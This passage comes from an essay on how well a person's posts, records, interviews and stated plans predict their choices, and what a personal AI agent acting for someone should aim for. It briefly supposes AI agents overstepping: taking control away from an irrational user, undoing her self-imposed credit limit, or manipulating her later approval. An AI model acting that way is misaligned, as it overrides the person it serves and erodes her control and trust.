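which is smallest when p = 0.72. The model has learned the posts perfectly, but the true rate of giving is 30%. The 63 people who neither gave nor wrote anything are missing from its training data.

Real training data are much more varied than this, including sales figures, scientific results and candid confessions. That variety may be why Claude Opus 5.5 could predict headline clicks fairly well without special training. Still, people seldom write about the product page they closed after two seconds or the appeal they ignored, so we should expect models to overestimate how often people act.

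Several results fit this expectation. The models in the shopping test rarely predicted that anyone would leave. Jung and An cite a study in which simulated customers voiced only half as much resistance as real people who did not buy. When Zhang and colleagues had models continue real discussion threads, the simulated users kept conversations going that real people would have dropped. In about 4% of the pairs of real users who interacted, each user replied to the other. The figure was 12% for the team's own model, 18% for GPT-5.4 and 46% for Qwen3.7-Max.

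The options people favour in writing can also differ from the ones they choose. In the Upworthy experiments, headlines with a question mark tended to get fewer clicks than other headlines for the same article. The 8-billion-parameter model tended to choose the question headlines when asked, but learned to avoid them after training on clicks. We might see the same pattern with Dina if the reasons people give for clicking on an appeal have little to do with what they click.

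The additional training that turns a language model into a helpful chatbot may make it worse at simulating people. The models that Wang and colleagues tested kept shopping when a person would have stopped, and the researchers suspect this is because the models had learned to complete tasks. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after chatbot training, using conversations from Reddit and elsewhere. Before this training, the models assigned about the same probability to real people's next remarks as to their own. Afterwards, they assigned a much higher probability to their own remarks than to the human ones.

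Kang and colleagues therefore recommend using the earlier versions to imitate people and having a chatbot choose the most suitable of several drafts. This might well imitate Dina's posts better. But the researchers tested only what people said next, and an earlier version of a model still has no data on people who neither gave nor wrote anything. Training on behavioural records can supply some of that information if the records include occasions when people did nothing.

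### Costly acts from public text alone

None of these researchers built a simulation from one person's public text alone and tested it against choices that required that person to give something up. The Amazon study comes closest, since reviews are public text and purchases cost money. But a customer's reviews also show what the customer bought, and the prompt included their usual categories, so we can't tell how much the model learned from the customer's opinions and style and how much from their purchases. The logs behind *Vela* also include earlier purchases. The text-only version of the simulated executives used only public material, but the researchers tested it with a questionnaire.

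Studies using simpler methods have come closer to testing directly whether public writing predicts choices. For example, Netzer and colleagues ranked borrowers using the text of their loan requests, and Angeli and Lowe compared academics who tweeted about racial justice with those who did not.

The shelter could run the missing experiment if enough followers agreed to share their posts and donation records. It would give a language model each follower's posts through June, excluding any that mention past donations, and ask it to predict who would donate in July. Most followers would not donate, so the model would need to identify the donors more accurately than a ranking based on age, income and the number of posts about dogs.

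## Which data predict which decisions

The shelter would have to collect the records for its experiment, but voter files already show who voted in elections. Rogers and Aida (2013), in *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, and Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased*, compared these files with what the same people had said beforehand in 29,403 telephone interviews about the 2008 presidential election, a 2009 election in New Jersey and the 2011 recall elections in Wisconsin.

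### Past votes and stated plans

Many people did not do what they had told the interviewer they would do. Among those who said they would vote, 13.3% failed to in 2008, 17.3% in Wisconsin and 54.2% in New Jersey. The New Jersey figure is high partly because that survey covered only people who had voted in 2008 but not in 2006. Of the people who said they would not vote, just over 54% voted anyway in 2008, as did 39.5% in Wisconsin and 29.3% in New Jersey. Some may have said no to get off the phone, and others may not have expected a campaign or a friend to change their minds.

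The next table divides people by what they said and by how often they had voted in two earlier elections. It gives the percentage who then voted.

| Election and answer | Voted in neither | Voted in one | Voted in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008: almost certain to vote | 64.8% | 80.1% | 93.5% |
| 2008: will not vote | 31.5% | 54.2% | 75.7% |
| New Jersey: will vote | 39.8% | 60.3% | 79.7% |
| New Jersey: will not vote | 24.2% | 48.9% | 66.4% |
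| Wisconsin: will definitely vote | 56.3% | 79.7% | 91.6% |
| Wisconsin: will not vote | 16.0% | 45.5% | 81.8% |

Regular voters who said they would stay at home turned out more often than people who had not voted recently but said they would. Some of these groups are small (only 70 regular voters said this in 2008), but the pattern is the same in all three elections.

Rogers and Aida also calculated how much of the variation in turnout each kind of information explained, in models that already included age and gender.

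| Information in the model | 2008 | New Jersey | Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated plan | 4.0% | 3.5% | 13.6% |
| Voting history | 10.8% | 5.5% | 18.1% |
| Both | 12.3% | 6.9% | 22.1% |

Stated plans predicted turnout poorly in 2008, partly because 84% of people said they were almost certain to vote. Those people had an 86.7% chance of voting, only slightly higher than the 84.1% chance for respondents overall.

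A researcher without a voter file can still ask people whether they voted in the past. In Wisconsin, 80% of people correctly recalled whether they had voted that April, and their answers predicted whether they would vote in the next election about as well as their stated plans did. Asking them about April first did not make their predictions of their own voting more accurate, so the wrong predictions were probably not just due to forgetting their own habits.

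Stated plans also misrepresented who would vote. Actual voters were older, more often white and more often registered with a party than nonvoters, but people who said they would vote differed little from people who said they would not. Younger, Black and unaffiliated people were more likely to say they would vote and then not do so. An agent that relied on stated plans would therefore make more mistakes for some groups than others.

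### What callers heard

A caller's impression of someone can help predict whether that person will vote, beyond the person's stated intention. In *Unacquainted callers can predict which citizens will vote* (Rogers, ten Brinke and Carney, 2016), campaign callers in New Jersey and Texas asked people whether they planned to vote, then estimated the chance that they would. Only 47% of those who said yes in New Jersey and 38% in Texas went on to vote. People rated as certain to vote were about twice as likely to do so as those rated as having no chance of voting, and the ratings still helped predict turnout after the researchers accounted for demographics and past voting.

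Recordings of the Texas calls suggest how the callers predicted who would vote. They were right to doubt people who paused before answering or sounded uncertain. But they also doubted people who sounded tense, which had no bearing on voting, and didn't notice that people who said "um" a lot were less likely to vote. A transcript would lose some of these cues, and a post would lose nearly all of them.

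The callers' ratings improved predictions about individuals only slightly. A model using them correctly classified 64.2% of the Texans who had said they would vote, but predicting that none of them would vote would have been right about 62% of the time. The callers also could not tell which of the people who said they would not vote would end up voting.

### Frequent acts and rare ones

Voting history may be an unusually good guide, since one election is much like another. Across many activities, Ouellette and Wood found a correlation of 0.59 between past and later behaviour for things people can do every day or week in a stable setting, such as wearing a seat belt. The correlation was only 0.27 for things they do once or twice a year in changing settings, such as giving blood.

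People also tend to intend what they have done before, so these correlations overlap. Let p be the correlation between past and later behaviour, i the correlation between intention and later behaviour, and o the correlation between past behaviour and intention. The weight that past behaviour deserves in a joint prediction is

weight = (p − i × o) ÷ (1 − o²)

and swapping p and i gives the weight for intention. Ouellette and Wood could estimate all three correlations from a smaller set of studies.

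| | p | i | o | Weight of past behaviour | Weight of intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent acts, stable settings | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Rare acts, changing settings | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.62 |

Past behaviour alone explains about 41% of the variance in frequent acts, and adding intentions explains about four percentage points more. For rare acts, intentions alone explain about 45%, and adding past behaviour explains only about one point more.

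Ouellette and Wood counted voting among the rare acts, which seems to contradict the results from the voter files. The files are better evidence about voting. Their estimate for rare acts comes from six sets of results, which varied widely and also covered flu shots and mammograms. Studies of this kind usually measure past behaviour with a single question, whereas Rogers and Aida had official records of two earlier elections.

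A newer and larger meta-analysis, *Effects of Habit and Intention on Behavior* (Hagger, Hamilton and colleagues, 2023), supports only part of the contrast. Across 267 studies, measures of habit predicted behaviour better when people could repeat the act often in a stable setting, but intentions predicted it about equally well either way. Past behaviour remained a strong predictor after the analysis accounted for habit and intention, and including it raised the variance explained from 17.8% to 24.2%.

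Habit accounted for only about a quarter of the link between past and later behaviour. A record may be useful mostly because the things that led someone to act before, such as income, friends and tastes, are still there. But nearly all the studies relied on people's own reports of their behaviour, and someone who exaggerates their exercise in March may well exaggerate it again in April.

### Stated prices and real payments

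Economists have a related problem when they ask people what they would pay for something. The difference between the stated amount and what people pay when the money is real is called hypothetical bias. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2019) found 77 studies that measured it for consumer purchases. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* looked at how people value goods more generally, using 462 observations from 87 studies, and concluded that people say they would pay twice as much as they actually would.

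An average factor of two doesn't show whether the answers rank people correctly. Suppose the shelter asks four followers how much they would give and then collects their gifts.

| | Anna | Ben | Carl | Dina | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated gift | $20 | $30 | $40 | $60 | $150 |
| Real gift, if everyone overstates equally | $10 | $15 | $20 | $30 | $75 |
| Real gift, if some overstate more than others | $10 | $30 | $20 | $15 | $75 |

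In both cases, people give half the total they said they would. In the first case, the shelter can halve each person's answer to know exactly what that person will give. In the second, stated and real gifts are almost uncorrelated, and an agent that gave $30 on Dina's behalf would give twice what she would have chosen. Experiments that ask one group and charge another can't distinguish the two cases.

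Better questions reduce the average bias. *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) found that it helps to warn people about the tendency to overstate, to make their answers count towards a real decision, or to ask how certain they are. A personal agent could easily ask Dina how sure she is, though this might not correct her answers by the right amount.

### Questionnaires against laboratory tasks

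Despite these results, asking people plain questions has often predicted what they do outside the laboratory better than watching them make choices for money inside it.

Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues (2019) gave the same people questionnaires and behavioural tasks that were supposed to measure self-control, and found that the two were barely related (*Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery*). *Measuring self-regulation in everyday life* reports that they used 22 questionnaires and 37 task measures, and that the questionnaires modestly predicted real-life outcomes. The tasks predicted those outcomes less well, according to *Cognitive tasks, anatomical MRI, and functional MRI data*, which builds on this work.

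Research on risk has produced a similar result. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, 1,507 adults completed 39 measures of risk-taking. Their stated willingness to take risks correlated only weakly with their choices in paid tasks, but it was related to how often they reported doing risky things. *Can We Infer Inter-Individual Differences in Risk-Taking From Behavioral Tasks?* adds that task results were less closely related to such reports than questionnaire answers were, and changed more from one occasion to the next.

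That instability is one reason the tasks predict poorly, since noise weakens any correlation. A task also covers a few minutes in one artificial situation, whereas people rating their own appetite for risk can draw on years of driving, spending and changing jobs. *How people know their risk preference* examines how people infer their preferences from such experiences. If people answer questionnaires this way, a good questionnaire partly summarises their past behaviour.

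The comparison favours questionnaires because the "real-life outcomes" were mostly self-reported too, so the same exaggeration could affect both. The title of *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency* indicates that general questions also have limits. As with attitudes, a question about the particular kind of risk should predict risk-taking better.

*Do Implicit Attitudes Predict Actual Voting Behavior Particularly for Undecided Voters?* found that openly stated attitudes predicted votes better than implicit attitudes, the automatic associations that people may not report. This was true for both decided and undecided voters, although some psychologists had hoped that implicit attitudes would reveal how undecided voters would vote.

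Park's group suggested giving simulations hypothetical choices about dividing money. This may well help predict choices in similar games, but the research on tasks gives little reason to expect it to help much in predicting how Dina saves or drives.

### Friends and Facebook Likes

Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015), in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, compared friends' judgments of personality with those of a computer model that saw only which Facebook pages a person had liked. Their sample contained 86,220 volunteers who had completed a personality questionnaire. The model's estimates correlated 0.56 with people's own answers, and friends' ratings correlated 0.49. According to Stanford News' *New Stanford research finds computers are better judges of personality*, only a spouse came close to the computer's accuracy.

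This test favors the model, because researchers can train it to match people's own questionnaire answers, while a friend may see something true that the person would deny. But the model also predicted outcomes such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health better than friends did, and it predicted some outcomes better than people's own personality ratings did.

Even so, a trait is only weakly related to any one choice, however well a model estimates the trait. Whether Dina has liked the shelter's page would probably predict her gift better than a personality profile would.

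### Background, experience and attitudes

*PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested which facts about a person help a language model predict what they will share with chatbots and other AI systems. It gave nine models different combinations of demographics, experience with AI and general attitudes to privacy for 1,000 people from five published studies. Here are the results for two of the models, as the percentage of answers they predicted correctly, or within 15 points on a 100-point scale.

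| Information about the person | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 35.9% |
| Experience with AI | 39.3% | 37.8% |
| Privacy attitudes | 38.6% | 38.0% |
| Both | 40.3% | 39.0% |

The best of the nine models scored 40.4%. Predicting the most common answer to each question for everyone scored 48.8%, although this baseline used people's real answers, which the models never saw. Demographics, which three of the five studies had recorded, helped least.

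Many of the models predicted behaviour less well from people's attitudes alone than from their experience alone. Flemings and Annavaram attribute this to the "privacy paradox", in which people who say they worry about privacy share their data anyway. The study is weak evidence for that explanation, though it may be right. The difference was often about a point, and Gemma did slightly better with attitudes. Most of the "behaviour" was also a survey answer, such as how often people said they gave a chatbot their name or phone number.

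The models did worst with people who had a lot of experience with AI but few worries about privacy. Flemings and Annavaram suspect that the models treated familiarity with AI as a sign of willingness to share data, when experienced users may be more careful than that. Extra information about Dina can therefore make a model's predictions worse.

The usefulness of background facts also depends on the outcome being predicted. In *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, Gao, Han and Liang (2026) described real Americans to a language model by their work, family and education, and asked it to predict their wages or whether they owned a home. Ordinary statistical models had to be trained on about 20 people to predict wages as well as the language model did, and on about 600 to match it on home ownership. The language model's general knowledge therefore substituted for far more data on home ownership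 than on wages.

### When records mislead

A record of past choices predicts a decision best when that decision resembles the earlier ones. If Dina has never chosen a pension, her shopping history contains no similar choice to base a prediction on. At most, it may show that she is generally careful with money.

Changed circumstances are a less obvious problem, because the log still looks complete. Dina may have given $20 every month for three years and then lost her job last week. Ouellette and Wood's results suggest trusting the record less when the setting that supported the behaviour has changed. An agent could watch for signs of this, like a new address or a missing salary payment, and ask Dina before continuing.

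It can also be unclear whose choice a record shows. A family may share one shopping account, and the person who places the order may not be the one who wanted the product. Even voter files, which have an entry for each individual, are hard to link to the right person. Rogers and Aida used phone number, age and gender to match interviews from randomly dialled landlines to voter records, and found a match for only 54%. Some household decisions are also compromises that don't reveal what any one person wanted. For example, Dina might prefer a flat in town and her husband a house by the sea, but they buy a house in the suburbs.

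Finally, a log of people's actions usually omits the other options they had. Bagaini et al. (2025), who reviewed 358 measures of risk preference in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, point out that owning a car gives people more opportunity to drive dangerously. A person with no speeding tickets may therefore be cautious or may not have a car.

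Suppose Anna received two appeals from the shelter and gave once, while Dina received ten and gave three times. The donor list makes Dina look more generous, but Anna said yes to half of her appeals and Dina to less than a third. The useful figure for a personal agent is

chance of giving when asked = gifts ÷ appeals received

and the shelter can calculate it only if it keeps a list of its appeals. With so few appeals, Anna's 50% is also very uncertain.

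### When to ask, and when to read

In the voter data, asking people whether they would vote improved predictions most when their voting record left the outcome open. In 2008, people who said they were almost certain to vote had roughly four times the odds of voting of people with a similar history who said they would not. The answer was about equally strong evidence whether people had voted in both earlier elections or in neither. Among those who had voted in both, turnout was 75.7% for people who said they would not vote and 93.5% for people who said they were almost certain to. Among those who had voted in neither, the figures were 31.5% and 64.8%.

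An interview can also cover plans people have not yet acted on and the reasons for their past choices. If Dina stopped giving in May, a log cannot show whether she was short of money or had quarrelled with the manager. An agent needs to know which before answering the next appeal.

A post can supply some of the same information without anyone having to ask. Dina may announce a new baby months before her purchases change much. The Prosper loan requests and the academics' tweets about racial justice added some predictive information to records such as credit grades and campaign donations, though in each case the writing was closely related to the outcome being predicted.

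The table below covers the sources discussed so far. "No direct comparison" means none of these studies compared the sources on the same people and the same outcome.

| Source | What it predicts well | What it misses | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of the same act | Voting, and frequent acts in stable settings | New decisions, changed circumstances, shared choices, missing options | Strong for voting; mostly self-reports for other acts |
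| Stated plan | Deliberate acts, and changes from past behaviour | People who say yes too readily, or say no and then act | Strong, with official records for voting |
| Attitude or risk questionnaire | General tendencies across many occasions | Single acts | Many large studies, but often with self-reported outcomes |
| Hypothetical payment | Not established for individuals | The real amount, which people overstate | Strong for averages; no direct comparison with records of past spending |
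| Laboratory task | Little outside the laboratory | Most real-life risk-taking and self-control | Large studies, mostly with self-reported outcomes |
| Long interview | Survey answers on subjects it covered | Choices in paid games | Good for opinions; no direct comparison with behavioural records |
| Demographics | Opinions linked to age, party or religion | Most differences between similar people | Direct comparisons in several simulation studies |
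| Caller's impression | Which people who say yes will vote | Which people who say no will vote | Two field studies with official records |
| Friends' ratings | Personality | Some life outcomes that Likes predict better | One large study; no direct comparison for single choices |
| Facebook Likes | Personality and some life outcomes | Reasons, and anything the person has not liked | One large study; no direct comparison for single choices |
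| Public text | Outcomes closely related to what the person wrote | Subjects the person avoids, and people who rarely post | A few direct comparisons with records; none using person simulations |

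## Whether an agent should copy a person's behaviour or their considered wishes

Even if a source predicted Dina's choices perfectly, we would still have to decide which choices a personal agent should make for her. Suppose she takes home $3,000 a month. In January she posts that she will save $300 a month this year, and she privately tells an interviewer the same. Her bank records show that in a typical month she spends $3,100 and puts the extra $100 on a credit card. To save $300 a month, she would have to spend $400 less.

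She now hands her finances over to an agent. What it does depends on which of these sources its developers trained it on.

| Source | What the agent does on payday | What it does during the month |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | Saves nothing | Buys what she usually buys, for about $3,100 |
| Posts | Moves $300 into savings | Stops her spending at $2,700, with little basis for choosing what to cut |
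| Interview | Moves $300 into savings for emergencies, because she described last year's vet bill | Cuts takeaways but keeps dinners with her sister, because she talked about both |

The agent trained on purchases would predict Dina's spending best, but she doesn't need an agent that overspends for her. The other two agents would predict her spending badly but might still serve her better. Developers therefore have to decide what the agent should aim for, such as the choices Dina makes, the wishes she states, or what she would endorse on reflection.

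### The case for copying choices

Anyone can say they want both savings and restaurant meals. But if Dina spends $40 on dinner, she can't also save it, so her purchases show how much of one she gives up for the other. Purchases are also hard to fake because a year of misleading ones would be expensive, unlike a misleading post, which is free. Economists call the preferences they infer from choices "revealed preferences."

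Choices can also convey things that people struggle to put into words. Ellis and Huang (2026) tested this in *Should I State or Should I Show?* with 267 Americans, who chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, with real money at stake. Participants then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose lotteries for them. They could look back at their own choices as they wrote. Finally, they made 13 new choices, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted these from different sets of information.

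| Information about the person | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |

Two carefully selected earlier choices were enough to match the written instructions. Choices had the largest advantage for people who often departed from standard economic theory, whose preferences can be easy to show through choices but hard to describe. For example, such a person might prefer a certain prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller.

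Participants were also poor at picking the agent that predicted them better. When the two agents differed in accuracy for a person, that person delegated to the more accurate one only 56% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance.

The experiment is good evidence that people leave things out when they write instructions. It can't show whether an agent should copy Dina's overspending, because it treats people's later choices as the right answers. Ellis and Huang leave open what to do about present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate rewards. Dina may have this bias, and her bank records may include many purchases she regrets.

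Someone who favours copying behaviour could reply that people often call a purchase a mistake when they just dislike paying for it. Dina's overspending is hard to dismiss as a slip because it has happened month after month. Perhaps she values dinners with her sister more than a savings balance, and an agent that cancelled them because of a post in January would be enforcing a goal she hardly holds. This could well be true, but we can't tell from her bank records.

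### Many goals fit the same behaviour

*The easy goal inference problem is still hard* describes a natural plan for building a helpful AI system: observe what the user says and does, infer their preferences, and act on them. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed that no amount of observed behaviour is enough on its own to infer a person's preferences.

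They describe a person with two components. The reward function scores outcomes by how much the person wants them. The planner is whatever turns those wants into actions, including all the person's biases and errors. Together they produce the behaviour:

planner(reward function) = behaviour

An observer sees only the right-hand side and has to work out both parts of the left. Suppose Dina has $300 to spare every payday and always spends it.

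| What Dina wants | How she turns wants into actions | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| To spend | Does what she wants most | Spends |
| To save | Gives in to whatever is in front of her | Spends |
| To save | Always does what she wants least | Spends |
| Nothing in particular | Spends out of habit, whatever she wants | Spends |

Every row fits her behaviour perfectly, but an agent that accepted the top row would spend the money, and one that accepted either of the next two would save it. More observation would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even when the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. For any behaviour and any goal, there is some planner that would produce that behaviour from that goal. Acting cautiously doesn't solve the problem either, because whatever the agent does, some goal remains possible for which its loss is at least half the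 worst possible loss.

Scientists usually deal with strange explanations by preferring simpler ones, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. By this measure the strange explanations are very simple. The bottom row needs little more than a description of the behaviour, since the goal is empty. Turning the top row into the third takes only two minus signs, one to reverse the goal and one to reverse the planner. A believable account of Dina, in which she wants to save but weakens when she is tired or out with her sister, has to specify when she weakens and by how much, so it is probably longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but do not prove it.

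The sign of the goal matters a great deal when an agent takes the goal out of the explanation and acts on it. Physics doesn't have this problem, because adding two cancelling minus signs to a theory leaves its predictions unchanged. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* similarly distinguishes modelling people to predict them from modelling them to find out what to satisfy.

People judge one another's goals all the time. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and judge from his confidence that he has the one hand that beats hers. We could probably find out which by watching her on other occasions, but only because we already assume a lot about what people want and what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these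 assumptions normative, and argue that an AI system needs some too. One might be that people who calmly describe a goal in private usually have it. Dina's interview is evidence about her goal only under that assumption, because talking to an interviewer is also behaviour.

Knowing how a person errs doesn't always solve the problem. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, studied people who discount the future hyperbolically, which means that a reward t steps away counts for only 1 ÷ (1 + t) of its full value. Their example is a gym membership, but the same numbers work for saving. Suppose that setting up a savings plan costs Dina 1 unit of effort now, going without treats costs her 16 a month later, and the security she gains is worth 30 a month after that. In January the plan is worth

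−1 − (16 ÷ 2) + (30 ÷ 3) = +1

so she sets it up. A month later, when she has to go without the treats, what remains is worth

−16 + (30 ÷ 2) = −1

so she spends the money. Only the date has changed. Her January post was sincere, and in February she still did what seemed best to her at the time. Skalse and Abate proved that the behaviour of people who discount in such ways does not generally reveal enough about their goals to determine the best course of action. There is also no single obvious meaning of "best" here, because January's Dina and February's Dina disagree.

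### The inversion problem

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this difficulty with an imagined smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and orders more of it. The pantry reliably restocks milk. But the owner can't resist Doritos, and has always limited how many they eat by keeping only a few small bags in the house. When the pantry detects that the bags empty quickly, it orders bigger ones, and the owner eats far more Doritos than they want to.

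The pantry predicts eating very well, but its owner bought it to satisfy their preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues call a task an inversion problem when its real goal depends on a mental state that the data don't directly measure, so one has to work backwards from behaviour. They compare this to sonar, which needs physics to turn an echo into a distance. Inferring a preference from a purchase similarly requires some psychology, because more purchase data would only improve the prediction of purchases.

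The same problem affects systems that imitate experts. Radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift, and a program trained to reproduce their diagnoses will also learn the errors they make when tired.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest some partial remedies. One is to compare behaviours that differ in how automatic they are. Dina's one-tap purchases at midnight are probably weaker evidence of her considered wishes than things she left in her basket for a day before buying. Giving more weight to the slower purchases isn't enough, because even those may be partly impulsive. Another remedy is to ask a small group of people which purchases they regret, learn what those purchases have in common, and apply the pattern to many other people. Even an imperfect result could be useful, because an agent could reorder dog food without hesitation while treating a late-night order for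 shoes as something Dina may or may not want.

### The case for following stated wishes

Stated wishes can include goals that don't show in a person's behaviour. Someone who has never had money to spare has no record of saving, however much they want to save. The reasons people give for their wishes can also guide an agent in new situations. If Dina says she wants savings because last year's vet bill frightened her, an agent has some idea what to do when she gets a pay rise, which it couldn't learn from her past purchases.

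People's stated wishes are often vague and tend to leave out difficult cases. A woman's wish to save $300 a month doesn't settle how much she should save in the month of her sister's wedding. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, found this problem when people described the feed they would like on Bluesky, a social network that allows custom feeds. People asked for "funny posts", for example, without considering how much sarcasm they would enjoy.

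Better questions can fill some of these gaps. All 400 participants first wrote a description of their ideal feed. Some then talked to an AI interviewer, which asked about the feed's purpose and raised cases they had overlooked. Others received similar guidance but revised their descriptions alone. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the new feed, 29% preferred the original and 23% were neutral. Preferences were split almost evenly among those who revised alone. The lottery experiment suggests that the problem lies more in what people write than in the limits of language, since Claude's written instructions worked about as well as the choices themselves.

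An agent that can see both Dina's instructions and her purchases still has to choose between them when they conflict. Ellis and Huang gave models both kinds of information and looked at cases where the two led to different predictions. Claude followed the written instructions in 67% of these cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%. If this carries over from lotteries to household budgets, whether Dina saves may depend partly on which company's model she uses.

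### Experiments with social media and news

Social media companies have faced this choice for years. Many rank posts by engagement, meaning how likely a user is to click, reply or linger. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested how well this matched what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants rated each tweet and said whether they wanted to see more like it, without being told which list it came from.

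| Outcome | Twitter's ranking compared with the most recent tweets, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political subjects only | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, so following their behaviour generally worked. The exception was politics, where anger attracts people's attention even when they would rather ignore it.

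The researchers then made a third list for each person, using the ten tweets from the same set that the person most wanted to see. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than the ones Twitter had picked, mostly because fewer came from the person's political opponents and they showed less hostility towards the person's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Stated wishes can therefore have their own biases. The researchers also had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of which Twitter's algorithm had picked.

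In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues found that Facebook's news feed, where people react to posts fairly automatically, gave lower rankings to posts by friends from other racial or religious groups. This bias remained after they accounted for how much users said they wanted to see each post. They found no detectable bias in the algorithm that suggests new friends, whom people choose more deliberately. In a related experiment, the algorithm was more detectably biased than the participants' own responses, according to the Becker Friedman Institute.

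*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) tested this more directly. First, 898 people rated news articles on how much they actually wanted to read each one and how much they would ideally want to. The researchers then trained one algorithm to predict the actual ratings and another to predict the ideal ones. Both algorithms used the same information about which other articles a person was inclined to read now or save for later.

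In the main experiment, the researchers recommended one article to each of 6,488 new people. The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the two algorithms would have made different recommendations. Answers in every row except the first are on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | Recommended by actual preference | Recommended by ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
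| Enjoyed it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People who received the ideal recommendations also said they would pay about 19% more for the service. The algorithm trained on ideals was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, and the other a story about a paternity scandal. If we judged by clicks alone, we would choose the second algorithm, even though people felt it had done them less good.

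This is encouraging evidence that an algorithm can predict people's ideals from their ordinary reactions once it has learned from a group who stated theirs, much as Kleinberg and colleagues proposed. But even the "actual" preferences were ratings, so the study did not compare what people said with a record of what they had done. People may also say that a worthy article made them better off for the same reason they say they would ideally read it. Finally, everyone read only one article, and someone who is glad to have read one piece about pensions may not want to keep reading them for a year.

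### What Dina would endorse on reflection

A person's considered wishes are an appealing target because they allow for errors in both what the person says and what they do. Dina might decide in December that the takeaways were a waste, the dinners with her sister were worth the money, and $300 a month was too ambitious. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines this kind of endorsement by judging a whole course of events by the person's later preferences. Dissatisfaction is high if the person would then prefer a readily available alternative, and the aim is to keep it below some tolerable level. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly define preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately, though they accept that nobody can measure a person's true preferences.

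There may be no fixed answer to measure. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) argues that people in new situations form their preferences by reflecting, rather than simply reporting ones they already had. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that changing the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. An agent that leads the reflection could therefore influence the result, and might persuade Dina in December that whatever it did was right. Armstrong and Mindermann also warn that an agent devoted to an irrational person's preferences may have a reason to take control away from that person.

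An agent should use reflection with restraint because of these problems, but Dina's habits and her January post are still not better guides. The agent could ask her at different times and in different words, and give little weight to approval it had argued for. It could favour actions she can undo. For example, it might move $300 into an account she can withdraw from at any time, then ask at the end of the month which withdrawals she was glad of. Her answers would help the agent distinguish spending she values from spending she regrets, which it can't do from her bank records or her post alone.

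### Posts about the person someone hopes to become

Dina's post may be good evidence of what she wants even if it predicts her behaviour poorly. Suppose 100 people post in January that they intend to save and 100 similar people don't.

| | Posted about saving | Did not post |
|---|---|---|
| Saved more that year | 25 | 20 |
| Wished in December that they had saved more, or were glad they had | 80 | 40 |

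With these invented numbers, the posts would be of little use to a bank that wants to predict deposits, but very useful to an agent that wants to know whether saving matters to someone. Scoring posts only against later behaviour would miss this difference. None of the experiments above followed people who had posted a goal to find out whether they still endorsed it later, so they can't show how large the difference is.

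Dina's post may also partly reflect social pressure, but her private interview makes the goal more credible. Better evidence would be a step that restricts her own spending, such as lowering her credit card limit. Like buying small bags of Doritos, this would show that behaviour can reveal a considered wish as well as a temptation. An agent trained only to keep her purchases going might treat the limit as an obstacle and ask the bank to raise it.

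A person can sincerely want to change without wanting to change everything at once. Dina may want to become a saver without giving up every takeaway this month, so an agent might start by moving $50 into her savings and increase the amount if she is happy with it. If she keeps taking the money back out and says each time that she is glad she did, the agent should stop moving it and ask her whether she still wants to save.

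## Building and testing an agent that acts for one person

An agent that moves $50 into savings and then asks Dina about it would be easy to build. Deciding what else to leave to the agent and finding out whether it acts as she would want are harder. Companies have begun to test agents that trade for real people. Medical ethicists have studied a similar problem for longer, because some patients can't say which treatment they want.

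### A market where agents did the trading

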